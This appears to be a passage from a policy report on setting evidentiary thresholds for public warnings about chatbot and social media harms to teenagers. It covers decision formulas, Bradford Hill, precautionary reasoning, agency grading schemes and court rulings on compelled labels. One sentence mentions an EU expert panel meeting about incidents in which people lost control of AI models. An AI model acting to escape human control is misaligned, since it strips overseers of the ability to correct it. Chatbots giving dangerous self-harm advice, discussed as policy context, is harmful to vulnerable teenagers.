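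Teenagers who leave a well-known chatbot may also choose a worse one. A warning about a product whose safeguards failed in some tests could send its users to a companion app that nobody has tested. Officials can reduce this risk by testing the likely alternatives first and by asking app stores or survey firms for usage figures before and after the warning. Ambrose advises against relying on warning labels to teach users about chatbot harms, and prefers parental controls and specific safeguards for conversations about suicide. Those safeguards would protect teenagers who never notice a label, if companies make them work.

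The conflict at home can be serious. One interview study with parents is titled *I tried to take my phone off my daughter and i got hit in the face*. Interviews can show that such quarrels happen but not how often. *Adolescents' Self-Regulation of Social Media Use* cites emerging evidence that open communication with parents, unlike parental rules, helps protect teenagers from mental health problems associated with social media. Families who talk openly may differ in other ways, but asking a child to show a parent what the chatbot says would probably cause fewer fights than taking away the phone.

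Warnings can also reinforce what parents already believe. Pew found that, among parents and teenagers at least somewhat concerned about teenagers' mental health, 44% of parents and 22% of teenagers named social media as the worst influence. Teenagers were more likely than parents to name bullying (17% against 9%) or pressures and expectations (16% against 8%). Teenagers may be wrong about the causes, but a parent who blames a chatbot may not ask about bullying. Without a warning, however, parents may miss a real risk. Emma Woodward, a psychologist at the Child Mind Institute, said in Fortune's *Some child psychologists say the U.S. surgeon general’s call for social media* (2024) that a label on social media would help caregivers "to understand, and be able to see" the risk.

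Officials are harder to hold responsible for failing to warn than for issuing a mistaken warning. A family that gives up a useful product because of a warning knows who issued it, but a teenager whom a chatbot has made depressed looks like any other depressed teenager. Officials should therefore estimate the harm from not warning even when nobody has complained.

A health office could measure several of these harms from a warning before announcing it nationally. It could send the draft to parents at randomly chosen schools in September and to those at the other schools in January. In December it could compare the two groups' chatbot use, sleep, mood, quarrels and sources of help. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) recommends assigning whole groups in this way to study policies that restrict social media, so that friends change their habits together.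 The delay would be hard to defend if the office already had good evidence of grave danger, but reasonable if it didn't know whether the warning would help.

Such a trial could not measure effects on suicide, which is too rare for a difference to show up in a few dozen schools, or on trust, which may take years to fall or recover. Officials can give only a rough range for these effects and publish the assumptions behind it. They will need that range when they decide how much evidence to require.

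## Setting how much evidence is enough

An evidentiary threshold is the amount and kind of evidence officials require before issuing a given warning. The right threshold depends on how much the warning would help if the harm is real and how much damage it would do if the harm isn't, so research alone can't determine it. Officials can calculate a threshold once they have rough estimates of the benefit and the damage.

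### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *B* the net benefit of a warning if it is, and *C* the net cost of the warning if it isn't. The warning has a probability *p* of gaining *B* and a probability 1 − *p* of losing *C*, so it does more good than harm on average when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*. Dividing by *B* + *C* gives the threshold:

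*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* affects the answer, so officials can measure them in any unit, such as cases of low mood or money, as long as it is the same for both.

| Ratio of *B* to *C* | Warn if the probability of harm is above | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | Advising parents to ask what a companion chatbot says to their child |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Advising teenagers to switch to a different chatbot |
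| 1 to 4 | 80% | Telling all teenagers to stop confiding in chatbots |

Doctors face the same choice when they consider treating a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical version, developed by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same rule, since the threshold equals *H* / (*B* + *H*). Doctors seldom use it because the calculated thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones at which they actually treat. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that this gap arises partly because people don't weigh benefits and harms equally.

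In the earlier example of a city where a warning leads 1,000 teenagers to give up a companion chatbot, the warning relieves 50 cases of low mood if the chatbot was harmful and causes 20 if it was helping. The threshold is 20 / 70, or 29%. An official who thinks that causing a case is twice as bad as failing to prevent one counts the 20 as 40, which raises the threshold to 44%. No study can show whether that official is right, so the office should publish the weighting along with the estimates.

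Some downsides of a warning arise whether or not the harm is real. In the same city, another 2,000 teenagers believe the warning but keep using the chatbot, and they may worry. If officials consider that worry as bad as 10 cases of low mood, they should subtract 10 from *B* and add 10 to *C*, which raises the threshold from 29% to 43%.

The rule gives bad answers if officials don't specify what *p* refers to. Imagine that reviewers see a 20% chance that the chatbot causes 5 extra cases per 100 users, a 40% chance that it causes only 1, and a 40% chance that it prevents 2. They might report a 60% chance that the chatbot is harmful. An official who combined that 60% with the benefit of 50 cases, which assumes the largest harm, would expect the warning to relieve a net 22 cases. Weighting each of the three effects by its own probability gives only 6.

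Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. If it is certain that the chatbot makes 5 in every 100 users depressed, then *p* is 100%, and the 5% is already part of *B*. An official who used 5% as *p* would find it far below the 29% threshold and would issue no warning, even though the harm is certain.

### Waiting for a better study

Officials can also put off the decision until better evidence arrives. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyses this option for doctors who can order a test, and derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and run the test and act on the result if it is in between.

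The same method works for the city's chatbot, with a few more assumptions. Suppose the 50 cases a warning would relieve, or the 20 it would cause, build up evenly over the 20 months before the company replaces the chatbot. A planned study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real, and a 10% chance of wrongly reporting harm if it isn't. If the study takes four months, a warning issued afterwards can still relieve 40 cases or cause 16. Waiting for the study, and warning only if it reports harm, therefore relieves 32 cases on average if the harm is real (80% of 40) and causes 1.6 if it isn't (10% of 16).

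If the probability of harm is 40%, warning now relieves a net 8 cases and waiting relieves about 12, so officials should wait. At 60%, warning now relieves 22 and waiting about 19, so officials should warn at once. The table gives the thresholds for studies of different lengths.

| Time the study takes | Do nothing below | Wait for the study between | Warn now above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5% | 5% and 51% | 51% |
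| 12 months | 5% | 5% and 36% | 36% |
| 20 months or more | 29% | Never | 29% |

A good study that will report soon is thus a strong reason to hold back, but a slow one is a weak reason.

These figures assume that officials can't take a warning back. If they could warn today, continue the study and cleanly withdraw the warning after a reassuring result, the threshold for warning now would be 29% in every row. In practice, most warnings can be only partly undone. Some families will never hear of the withdrawal. An early warning can also bias the study, because the teenagers who keep using the chatbot will be the ones who ignored the advice, and they may differ from the rest.

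### Bradford Hill's graded standard

In a 1965 lecture, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill reached a similar conclusion without a formula. The lecture is famous for nine considerations that help researchers judge whether an association is causal. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, argue that readers have neglected the lecture's last page and a half, where Hill discussed when to act.

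Hill wanted "differential standards before we convict" and gave three examples. He thought "relatively slight evidence" might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistake would do no great harm. "Fair evidence" might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably caused cancer with one that didn't. But he wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone made people burn a fuel they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed.

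The principle is sound, but the first example shows how easily an official can underestimate *C*. Phillips and Goodman object that Hill dismissed women's preferences and offered no evidence that restricting the drug would be harmless. They also note the irony that Bendectin, a popular drug for morning sickness, later left the market and then regained its reputation. Officials who have never used a companion chatbot could make the same mistake about teenagers who rely on one.

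Hill set his most demanding standard of evidence for forcing people to change their behavior. Warning smokers of a danger leaves them free to keep smoking, so it does less harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. An official could therefore fairly cite Hill both to support an early warning about chatbots and to oppose an early ban.

Hill also complained that the "glitter of the *t* table", a tool for testing statistical significance, distracted researchers from the poor quality of their data. A significant result does not give officials the *p* in the rule. Significance at the 5% level means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no association. It does not mean the harm is 95% likely, and the test does not account for confounding. Phillips and Goodman add that treating significance as the condition for action tempts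 researchers to adjust their methods until a result passes. If officials would ban an easily replaced chemical at, say, a 50-50 chance of danger, researchers would gain little by pushing a result just over the significance threshold.

### Whether scientists can leave values to officials

Hill thought that the stakes should influence what people do about the evidence but not how scientists analyse it. Some philosophers doubt that scientists can keep the stakes out of their analysis. *Inductive Risk* quotes Richard Rudner's classic argument from 1953. Rudner pointed out that no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He held that this decision depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. Heather Douglas wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof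 accordingly".

Scientists can report that a harm is, say, 40% likely without accepting or rejecting the claim that it will happen, and let officials decide whether that is enough. This approach is mostly right for warnings, because the rule for issuing them uses a probability and officials answer to the public for the consequences.

But scientists must make some choices before they can estimate a probability. A team that counts suicidal conversations must decide whether "I can't do this anymore" qualifies. Counting it will identify more teenagers in danger, but also some who are only frustrated with homework. A team that fears missing a harm more than raising a false alarm will tend to count it. A health office can make this judgement visible by asking reviewers for the probability of harm under both definitions. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the decision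 depends on the definition, and officials should say so.

### The precautionary principle

People who want early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, as Kennedy did in his letter introducing the 2026 advisory. Haidt and Rausch describe a weaker version, which is to take preventive action when there is credible evidence that harm is possible, especially if the action costs little. Phillips and Goodman describe stronger versions, which would restrict a product until someone proves that it does not cause harm. They object that this "merely reverses the default". Regulators who wait for proof, whether of harm or of safety, ignore what they already know about how likely the harm is.

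The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, more basically, that action and inaction both carry risks, so a strict precautionary principle would forbid both. Telling lonely teenagers to stop using a chatbot could protect them from dangerous advice but leave them with nobody to confide in, which means precaution can favour either issuing the warning or saying nothing. The FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants was also precautionary, and researchers still disagree about whether it caused deaths.

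Sunstein's objection defeats the strict version but not the weaker one, because an action that imposes little burden also carries little risk. The weaker version is the basic rule with a small *C*, so it supports advising people to keep phones out of bedrooms even if the evidence that social media causes depression is poor.

Catastrophic harms raise a different problem because they can make the threshold extremely low. If officials value preventing an AI-assisted pandemic a million times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million. No reviewer can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, so almost any frightening story would qualify for a warning. Part of the mistake is counting the whole disaster as *B*, when a warning usually prevents only a small part of it. If the warning would avert a thousandth of the damage, the threshold rises to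 about one in a thousand. Officials would still be guessing at a very low probability, but they can at least ask what the warning would lead anyone to do.

### Testing the case for "preponderance of the evidence"

Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge social media as a civil jury would, by "the preponderance of the evidence", which means asking whether a claim is more likely true than false. They explain that criminal courts require much more because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, whereas in civil cases neither error is consistently worse. The civil standard corresponds to equal values of *B* and *C*, and a threshold of 50%.

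Yet Haidt and Rausch do not think the two errors about social media are equally bad. They argue that wrongly calling it unsafe would mainly make children wait until 16 for an account, while wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic. If the second error is ten times as bad as the first, the threshold is 9%. Their 50% test is therefore stricter than their own premises require. This does not weaken their argument, since evidence that passes a 50% test also passes a 9% one.

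The weak point is Haidt and Rausch's estimate of *C*. In a Pew survey they cite, 74% of teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to what was happening in their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch set these answers aside because they argue that a product's safety depends on whether it harms a substantial share of users, not on whether others benefit. That is a reasonable definition of "unsafe", but the benefits still matter when officials decide what to do, because a restriction could take them away to prevent what turns out to be a small harm.

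Their evidence that young people would welcome a restriction is also weaker than it looks, because the people surveyed were too old to lose their accounts. In a British survey of 16- to 24-year-olds, 55% said life would be better if the government banned social media for under-16s, and 22% said it would be worse.

Critics weigh the harms of restrictions differently. The National Academies committee found benefits for teenagers who lack support offline, and Ambrose argues that age checks make companies collect more personal information and inconvenience adults. If a mistaken restriction would do twice as much harm as a justified one would do good, the threshold for imposing it is 67% confidence that it is justified. Much of the apparent disagreement about the studies may actually be about this ratio of harm to benefit.

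Haidt and Rausch also argue for a minimum age of 16, which has greater downsides than advice and could achieve more. Advice that would prevent 50 cases of depression if social media is harmful, and do damage equal to 5 cases if it isn't, has a threshold of 9%. An age limit that would prevent 500 cases or do damage equal to 500 has a threshold of 50%. An official who thinks there is a 40% chance that social media is harmful could consistently issue the advice and oppose the age limit.

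Officials also need to decide which claim they are judging. Haidt and Rausch distinguish whether social media is safe for teenagers today from whether it caused the rise in mental illness during the 2010s, and admit that the second is harder to prove. Only the first matters for a warning to today's parents. They say Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was answering the historical question when he cited the National Academies' conclusion about population-wide effects to the Senate in 2024. Their reply is only partly convincing, because they also argue that harm to millions of teenagers is itself a change in the population. If so, the National Academies' doubts are relevant to both questions.

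The probability of some harms is hardly in dispute. An internal Instagram survey found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Officials should tell parents this whether or not social media causes depression, but they should check such figures before extrapolating from them. Haidt and Rausch apply the 13% to 39 million American adolescents and get 5.7 million a week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and the 39 million includes older teenagers and people who don't use Instagram.

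### Minimum viable evidence

Orben and Matias propose a lower threshold for a different decision, when to start testing remedies. Under their "minimum viable evidence" system, described by the University of Cambridge, policymakers and researchers would adjust how much evidence of harm they require first. Orben says that designers and scientists often need causal evidence of harm before they can test an intervention. She and Matias would study the harm and test interventions at the same time, because a test can help reveal the harm. If making a chatbot pause at midnight improves teenagers' sleep, for instance, the chatbot was probably keeping some of them awake.

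Panels would decide how much evidence is enough. They might be made up of people from affected communities, members of the public, or experts who make rapid assessments ("science courts"). If a company obstructed or failed to support independent research, and kept its own safety testing secret, researchers would need less evidence to begin.

This is a good rule for tests. A trial of midnight pauses might involve 2,000 volunteers, whom the researchers can watch for ill effects and who can leave at any time. Being wrong does little harm, and the trial produces useful information even if the pauses fail. The rule also gives companies a reason to open their records, because secrecy no longer delays the search for remedies.

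Officials should not lower the evidence threshold for a public warning simply to punish a company for hiding its data. A warning reaches millions of people whom nobody is monitoring, and a mistaken one mostly harms families rather than the company. A lonely teenager who gives up a helpful chatbot because of a mistaken warning loses just as much whether or not its maker hid data.

Obstruction can still affect the decision in two legitimate ways. It makes a good study less likely to arrive soon, so officials have less reason to wait. In the city example, if a company's secrecy stretches a four-month study to twelve months, the threshold for warning now falls from 51% to 36%. A refusal to share results may also suggest that the results are bad, which would raise *p*. That inference is weak, because companies keep harmless records secret too, and a small developer may have no safety research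 to share.

A possible harm can also get attention before anyone issues a warning. Consumer Reports describes a "Bad if True" list, an idea from Orben and Matias, on which a central registry would log early evidence of severe incidents. Scientists could use the list to decide what to study, and companies could use it to see what they might need to fix, but an entry would not confirm a harm. Entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. An entry could require very little evidence, as long as people understood what the list meant. But if a newspaper reported that a chatbot was "on the list of digital harms", many parents would take that as a warning. The registry would therefore need to state the uncertainty in each entry, not only on a page explaining the method.

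### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Similar questions arise in the wider debate about AI regulation. In September 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that month that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", and that legislating without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and also called for an approach based on evidence and science.

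Transformer, a publication about AI, reported a sudden increase in such calls, many of them from people who doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. According to the article, the calls implied that policymakers should leave catastrophic risks alone until they learned more. That criticism is fair to some who used the phrase but less fair to Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted research on extreme risks and a system of laboratory tests and real-world monitoring that would give society time to respond.

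Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence.

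Some critics object that such rules burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on their list. Others fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. This second answer is strong in principle, but it assumes that policymakers will read the information well. Even expert bodies sometimes fail to do so, as the worst citations in the social media documents show.

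Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who signed *A Path* had company ties that the paper didn't disclose. It later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Such ties don't make the argument wrong, but readers should know about them.

The two groups disagree less about thresholds than their rhetoric suggests. Highly committal policies have a large *C* and process rules have a small one, so both positions are compatible with Hill's. Neither position determines how much evidence a public warning needs, since even an advisory with no legal force can be costly.

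Critics of youth technology laws mostly object to burdensome measures. In *The Science is Not Settled*, a post from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Alajaji (2026) accuses state lawmakers of regulating on "shockingly shaky science" when they propose to restrict young people's social media use. That objection is much weaker against a statement that researchers disagree. It applies fully to a warning that uses phrases such as "public health epidemic", which Alajaji also criticises, because they imply that the science is settled.

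Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a policy institute, likewise opposes bans and recommends more research. But Ambrose also favours safeguards for conversations about suicide, and writes that child suicides and other recent events establish "a clear need" for effective chatbot rules. So even a critic of rushed legislation does not require proof that chatbots worsen teenagers' mental health on average before companies have to fix a dangerous failure.

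### When nobody agrees on the numbers

Officials deciding whether to warn the public about a chatbot can't wait years for scientists to agree, even if they hope to avoid estimating probabilities that way. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. He argues that AI policy has no established way of forming one and that a leading AI research conference should provide it. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has produced six major assessments in 37 years, a pace that might suit a treaty.

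Researchers might agree on what is unknown sooner than they agree on whether AI causes a harm, and that earlier agreement might help officials. Scientific consensus can cover areas of uncertainty, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. For example, researchers who disagree about whether chatbots cause depression might agree within weeks that nobody has run a long trial in teenagers.

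For everything else, officials can work with ranges. Suppose a proposed warning would relieve between 30 and 60 cases if the harm is real and cause between 10 and 40 if it isn't. The most favourable combination gives a threshold of 14% (10 / 70), and the least favourable gives 57% (40 / 70). The office should warn if every reviewer puts the probability of harm above 57%, and should not if every reviewer puts it below 14%, even if the reviewers disagree on the exact number.

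The office should collect the reviewers' probabilities before telling them the threshold, so that nobody can adjust an estimate to cross it. It should also publish its estimates of *B* and *C* before it sees the reviewers' answers. These precautions won't help if the research summary is slanted, because a summary that overstates the evidence would push every reviewer's estimate in the same direction. In the World Happiness Report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence can cause unintended harm.

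Reviewers' estimates will often fall between the two limits. The office then has to find out which uncertainty matters most. If the reviewers put the probability of harm anywhere from 20% to 70%, a study of the chatbot's effects would be the most useful next step. If they all say about 40%, the uncertainty is mainly about what the warning would do, and a small trial of the draft warning would be quicker and more useful. Officials could also issue a milder warning in the meantime, because a warning that does less damage if wrong needs less evidence.

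## Matching the strength of the warning to the evidence

A health office that suspects a chatbot of harming teenagers can ask doctors to report cases, name one product, advise all parents, or ask lawmakers to require a label. To decide how much evidence each option needs, the office can borrow from the written rules of agencies that deal with cigarettes, medicines, chemicals and software. American courts have their own rule for labels.

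### How other agencies grade evidence

| System | What reviewers ask of the evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's Reports on smoking | Is it enough to infer cause, suggestive but not enough, inadequate to tell either way, or suggestive of no causal link? | A verdict for each disease |
| US drug labels | Is there "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a clinically significant hazard? | The manufacturer must add a warning |
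| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) | Does the substance cause cancer (Group 1), probably (2A) or possibly (2B), or can nobody classify it (3)? | A published classification |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | Do the benefits of a preventive service outweigh its harms, or is there insufficient evidence to tell? | A letter grade, or an "I statement" for insufficient evidence |
| List of exploited software flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Does the flaw have an official identifier, have attackers used it, and is there a clear fix? | Federal civilian agencies must fix it by a deadline |
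| EU scientific panel on AI | Is there "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at Union level? | The AI Office may investigate |

The smoking scale separates a lack of evidence from evidence that there is no effect. If nobody has run a long trial of a chatbot in teenagers, the evidence may be inadequate. Ten good trials that found no difference would suggest that the chatbot doesn't cause the harm. The Surgeon General's office did not use these grades in its 2026 screen advisory, which referred to "sufficient evidence of potential harms". That wording resembles the top grade for smoking, which means that the evidence is sufficient to infer cause, but a "potential" harm has not yet been established.

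The drug-label test is easier to meet, because regulators don't need definite proof of cause. The pooled antidepressant trials easily met it, and a few careful case reports might too. This low standard suits a label that a doctor reads alongside evidence of the drug's benefits. Chatbots have no prescriber and no official account of their benefits, so officials who borrow the test would have to describe the benefits themselves.

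IARC grades hazard, not risk. It puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoking because it finds convincing evidence that both cause cancer, although smoking causes far more of it. A similar classification for AI would put a chatbot that almost never gives dangerous advice in the same group as one that gives it every day, so the grade alone would be of little use to parents.

The Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of outside experts, judges what doctors do about a danger. It issues an "I statement" when there is insufficient evidence to weigh a service's benefits and harms, and it uses a separate grade to advise against a service. In 2022 it issued an I statement on screening teenagers for suicide risk, even though teenage suicide is a serious problem. A health office could judge its own advice in the same way. It might find good evidence that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous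 replies, but insufficient evidence that teenagers who stop using it end up better off.

CISA requires proof that attackers have used a flaw before adding it to its list, so a laboratory demonstration is not enough. The PHP flaws of October 2026 would not have qualified based on the researchers' audits alone, though the later attacks on decoy servers might have counted. The rule works because CISA's list helps agencies decide what to repair first, and they can learn of new flaws elsewhere. A first warning to the public would often come too late if officials waited for this proof. CISA's requirement for a clear fix is more useful to copy, since a warning mainly worries people if they can't act on it.

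The EU's qualified alerts have the lowest threshold of the six, but there is no public record of how experts apply it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the European Commission would rely on these alerts to monitor AI models for a year, until its full powers began in August 2026. The Commission didn't appoint the expert panel that sends the alerts until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send them for the first ten of those twelve months.

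The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, describes the meeting but mentions no qualified alert. The panel may have sent one without the public knowing, since its members have signed declarations of confidentiality. The Commission could publish the number of alerts without revealing their contents, which would at least show whether experts find the "reason to suspect" test usable.

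### The legal test for compelled warnings

An American official can legally issue an advisory based on disputed evidence because the government is speaking for itself. But the First Amendment limits the government's power to make private parties speak, including by forcing companies to display a warning. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, has sued over all four state laws that require warning labels on social media, though it accepts that a government with a view may "speak for itself" (NetChoice, 2026).

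The main test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. When a warning fails this test, judges apply a tougher one. Few laws survive the toughest, strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

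Courts may block a mandatory warning when experts disagree about the harm, as happened with the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably carcinogenic, which triggered a California law requiring cancer warnings on products. The US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state could not compel the warning, because the claim was not purely factual and uncontroversial. The court also rejected California's alternative version, which mentioned both agencies' conclusions, because it still gave readers the impression that glyphosate was dangerous.

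The case shows the risk officials take when they turn a hazard classification into a label. IARC's statement about glyphosate accurately reported IARC's opinion, but that did not make it an uncontroversial fact about the product.

### From Murthy's call to four state laws

Murthy called in 2024 for a warning label on social media, which needed an act of Congress, according to ParentMap's *Surgeon General Calls for Social Media Warning Labels for Kids*. His evidence included a 2019 study of more than 6,000 adolescents, apparently the source of the "double the risk" claim in his 2023 advisory. Federal legislation stalled, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* (2025), and states acted instead.

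| State | Who sees the warning | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Minors | A court blocked the law in November 2025, and the state has dropped its appeal |
| Minnesota | Every user, at every visit | Due on 1 July 2026, but the state was not enforcing it then; NetChoice has sued |
| California | Minors | Due to take effect in 2027; NetChoice has sued |
| New York | Users of platforms with features the state considers addictive | Signed in December 2025; NetChoice sued on 13 November 2026 |

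In the case that has gone furthest, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) considered whether the state could make social media companies give minors "non-commercial disclosures" about the alleged health effects of their platforms. Goldman (2025), in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional*, explains that the judge found that the *Zauderer* test did not apply, used strict scrutiny instead and concluded that the law failed it. According to Calvert (2026), in *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, the law failed mainly because it wasn't narrowly tailored. The court issued a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the case continues, rather than a final judgment.

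Colorado appealed, arguing that its notices gave young users "factual, research-based information", according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). A bipartisan coalition of 18 attorneys general agreed in a brief described in *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups told the appeals court that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

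Then, on 2 December 2026, Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026). WLF, which had filed a brief on NetChoice's side, calls the outcome a victory. Its effect outside Colorado is limited, because the appeals court will no longer decide the question in this case, and judges in other states may find the trial court's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

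Minnesota's law is broader. NetChoice objects in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that platforms would have to show the state's warning to every user "every single time they access the site". MPR News (2026) checked several sites on the morning the law was due to take effect and found no warning labels. The state attorney general's office said it was not enforcing the law while the case continued.

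A narrower label could describe a feature instead of a disease, for example by telling users that the app will keep loading new posts until they stop. Nobody could reasonably dispute that statement about an app with infinite scroll. New York's law addresses features such as "likes" and push notifications, but Mion (2026), in *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, reports that NetChoice is challenging it on the same First Amendment grounds. NetChoice objects to what Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls "state-scripted" messages. The word "addictive" is also open to dispute.

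### How scientific disagreement becomes a legal defect

In June 2026 NetChoice amended its complaint against Minnesota. MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) quotes NetChoice's objection that the effects of social media on mental health are "the subject of intense scholarly and social debate". If the court accepts that this debate makes the message controversial, Minnesota will have to defend the law under a tougher standard than the *Zauderer* test before the scientific dispute is settled.

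A company challenging a compelled label can cite official documents as evidence of controversy, including the National Academies report and the 2023 advisory's own caveats. This gives a state that wants to compel a label a reason to prefer reviewers who leave out their doubts. Choosing reviewers that way would be dishonest, and it would also be a poor legal strategy because the company's lawyers can cite the other reviews.

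Minnesota answers that companies have used this tactic before. In *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), the state compares social media platforms with tobacco companies, which promised for decades that smoking was safe and invoked the First Amendment against warning labels. That history is a good reason for courts not to let an industry create a controversy by paying for one, but it is a weaker defence of this label because the most prominent doubts about social media research come from academics and an independent committee. Also, no Surgeon General's Report has given social media the causal grade that smoking has for lung cancer.

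California's label shows how far careful drafting can help. Its text, quoted in MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*, attributes the warning to the Surgeon General and acknowledges that social media may benefit some young users. It then describes social media as "associated with significant mental health harms" and not "proven safe". Each part is defensible on its own, since Murthy did issue that warning, researchers have found associations, and nobody has proved that social media is safe.

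A warning may still fail as a whole even if each sentence is literally true. Many parents will take "associated with" to mean "causes", and "not proven safe" applies to most things that nobody has to test before selling. The appeals court that rejected the glyphosate warning, which also covers California, considered the overall impression as well as the literal truth of each sentence. NetChoice argues that California is using the platforms as a "mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) objects that such labels convey "subjective" warnings and will waste public money on lawsuits.

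A state could reduce the legal risk by waiting for an independent body to formally grade the evidence of causation, or by requiring companies to state only facts that both sides accept. It could also run its own advertisements, which may reach fewer teenagers than a label inside the app but don't require a company to speak.

### Chatbot disclosure laws

States have moved faster on chatbots than they did on social media. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, ten of them with provisions for minors. It also reports little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population.

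Many of the laws avoid that difficulty because they don't require companies to make a claim about health. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) describes laws in California and New York that make companies tell users they aren't talking to a human. The companies must also have procedures for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis lines. Few disclosures are as factual and uncontroversial as the statement that a chatbot is not human. A statement in New York's bill that a companion "is unable to feel emotion" is easier to dispute, because philosophers and scientists still debate whether AI systems could have feelings.

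A true disclosure can still be useless or harmful. New York requires chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and California has similar rules for minors. The State News (2026) reports that the researchers Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius see too little evidence for repeated reminders. Most users presumably know they are talking to software. A reminder might help someone who is losing touch with reality, do nothing for a student checking her homework, and hurt a lonely person who has just confided something painful.

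Lawmakers could let companies test reminders on randomly chosen groups of consenting adults before requiring them for everyone. The tests should measure how users sleep, feel and deal with other people, not whether they can repeat the reminder. For minors, the case for crisis referrals is stronger than the case for timed reminders, because a referral responds to something in the conversation.

### Bernstein's proposal to treat bans as recalls

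A warning leaves a dangerous product in use and relies on people to avoid it. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes letting regulators remove or repair the product instead. New companion chatbots would need approval before launch, as medicines do. Companies would have to report harms from chatbots already on the market, and a regulator could order a recall if they failed to act.

There are good practical reasons to use recalls. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because manufacturers know that a regulator could force one. Carmakers already repair some vehicles with remote software updates, and a chatbot company could fix its product the same way. If a chatbot tells teenagers how to hide self-harm, fixing it immediately is better than relying on their parents to see an alert.

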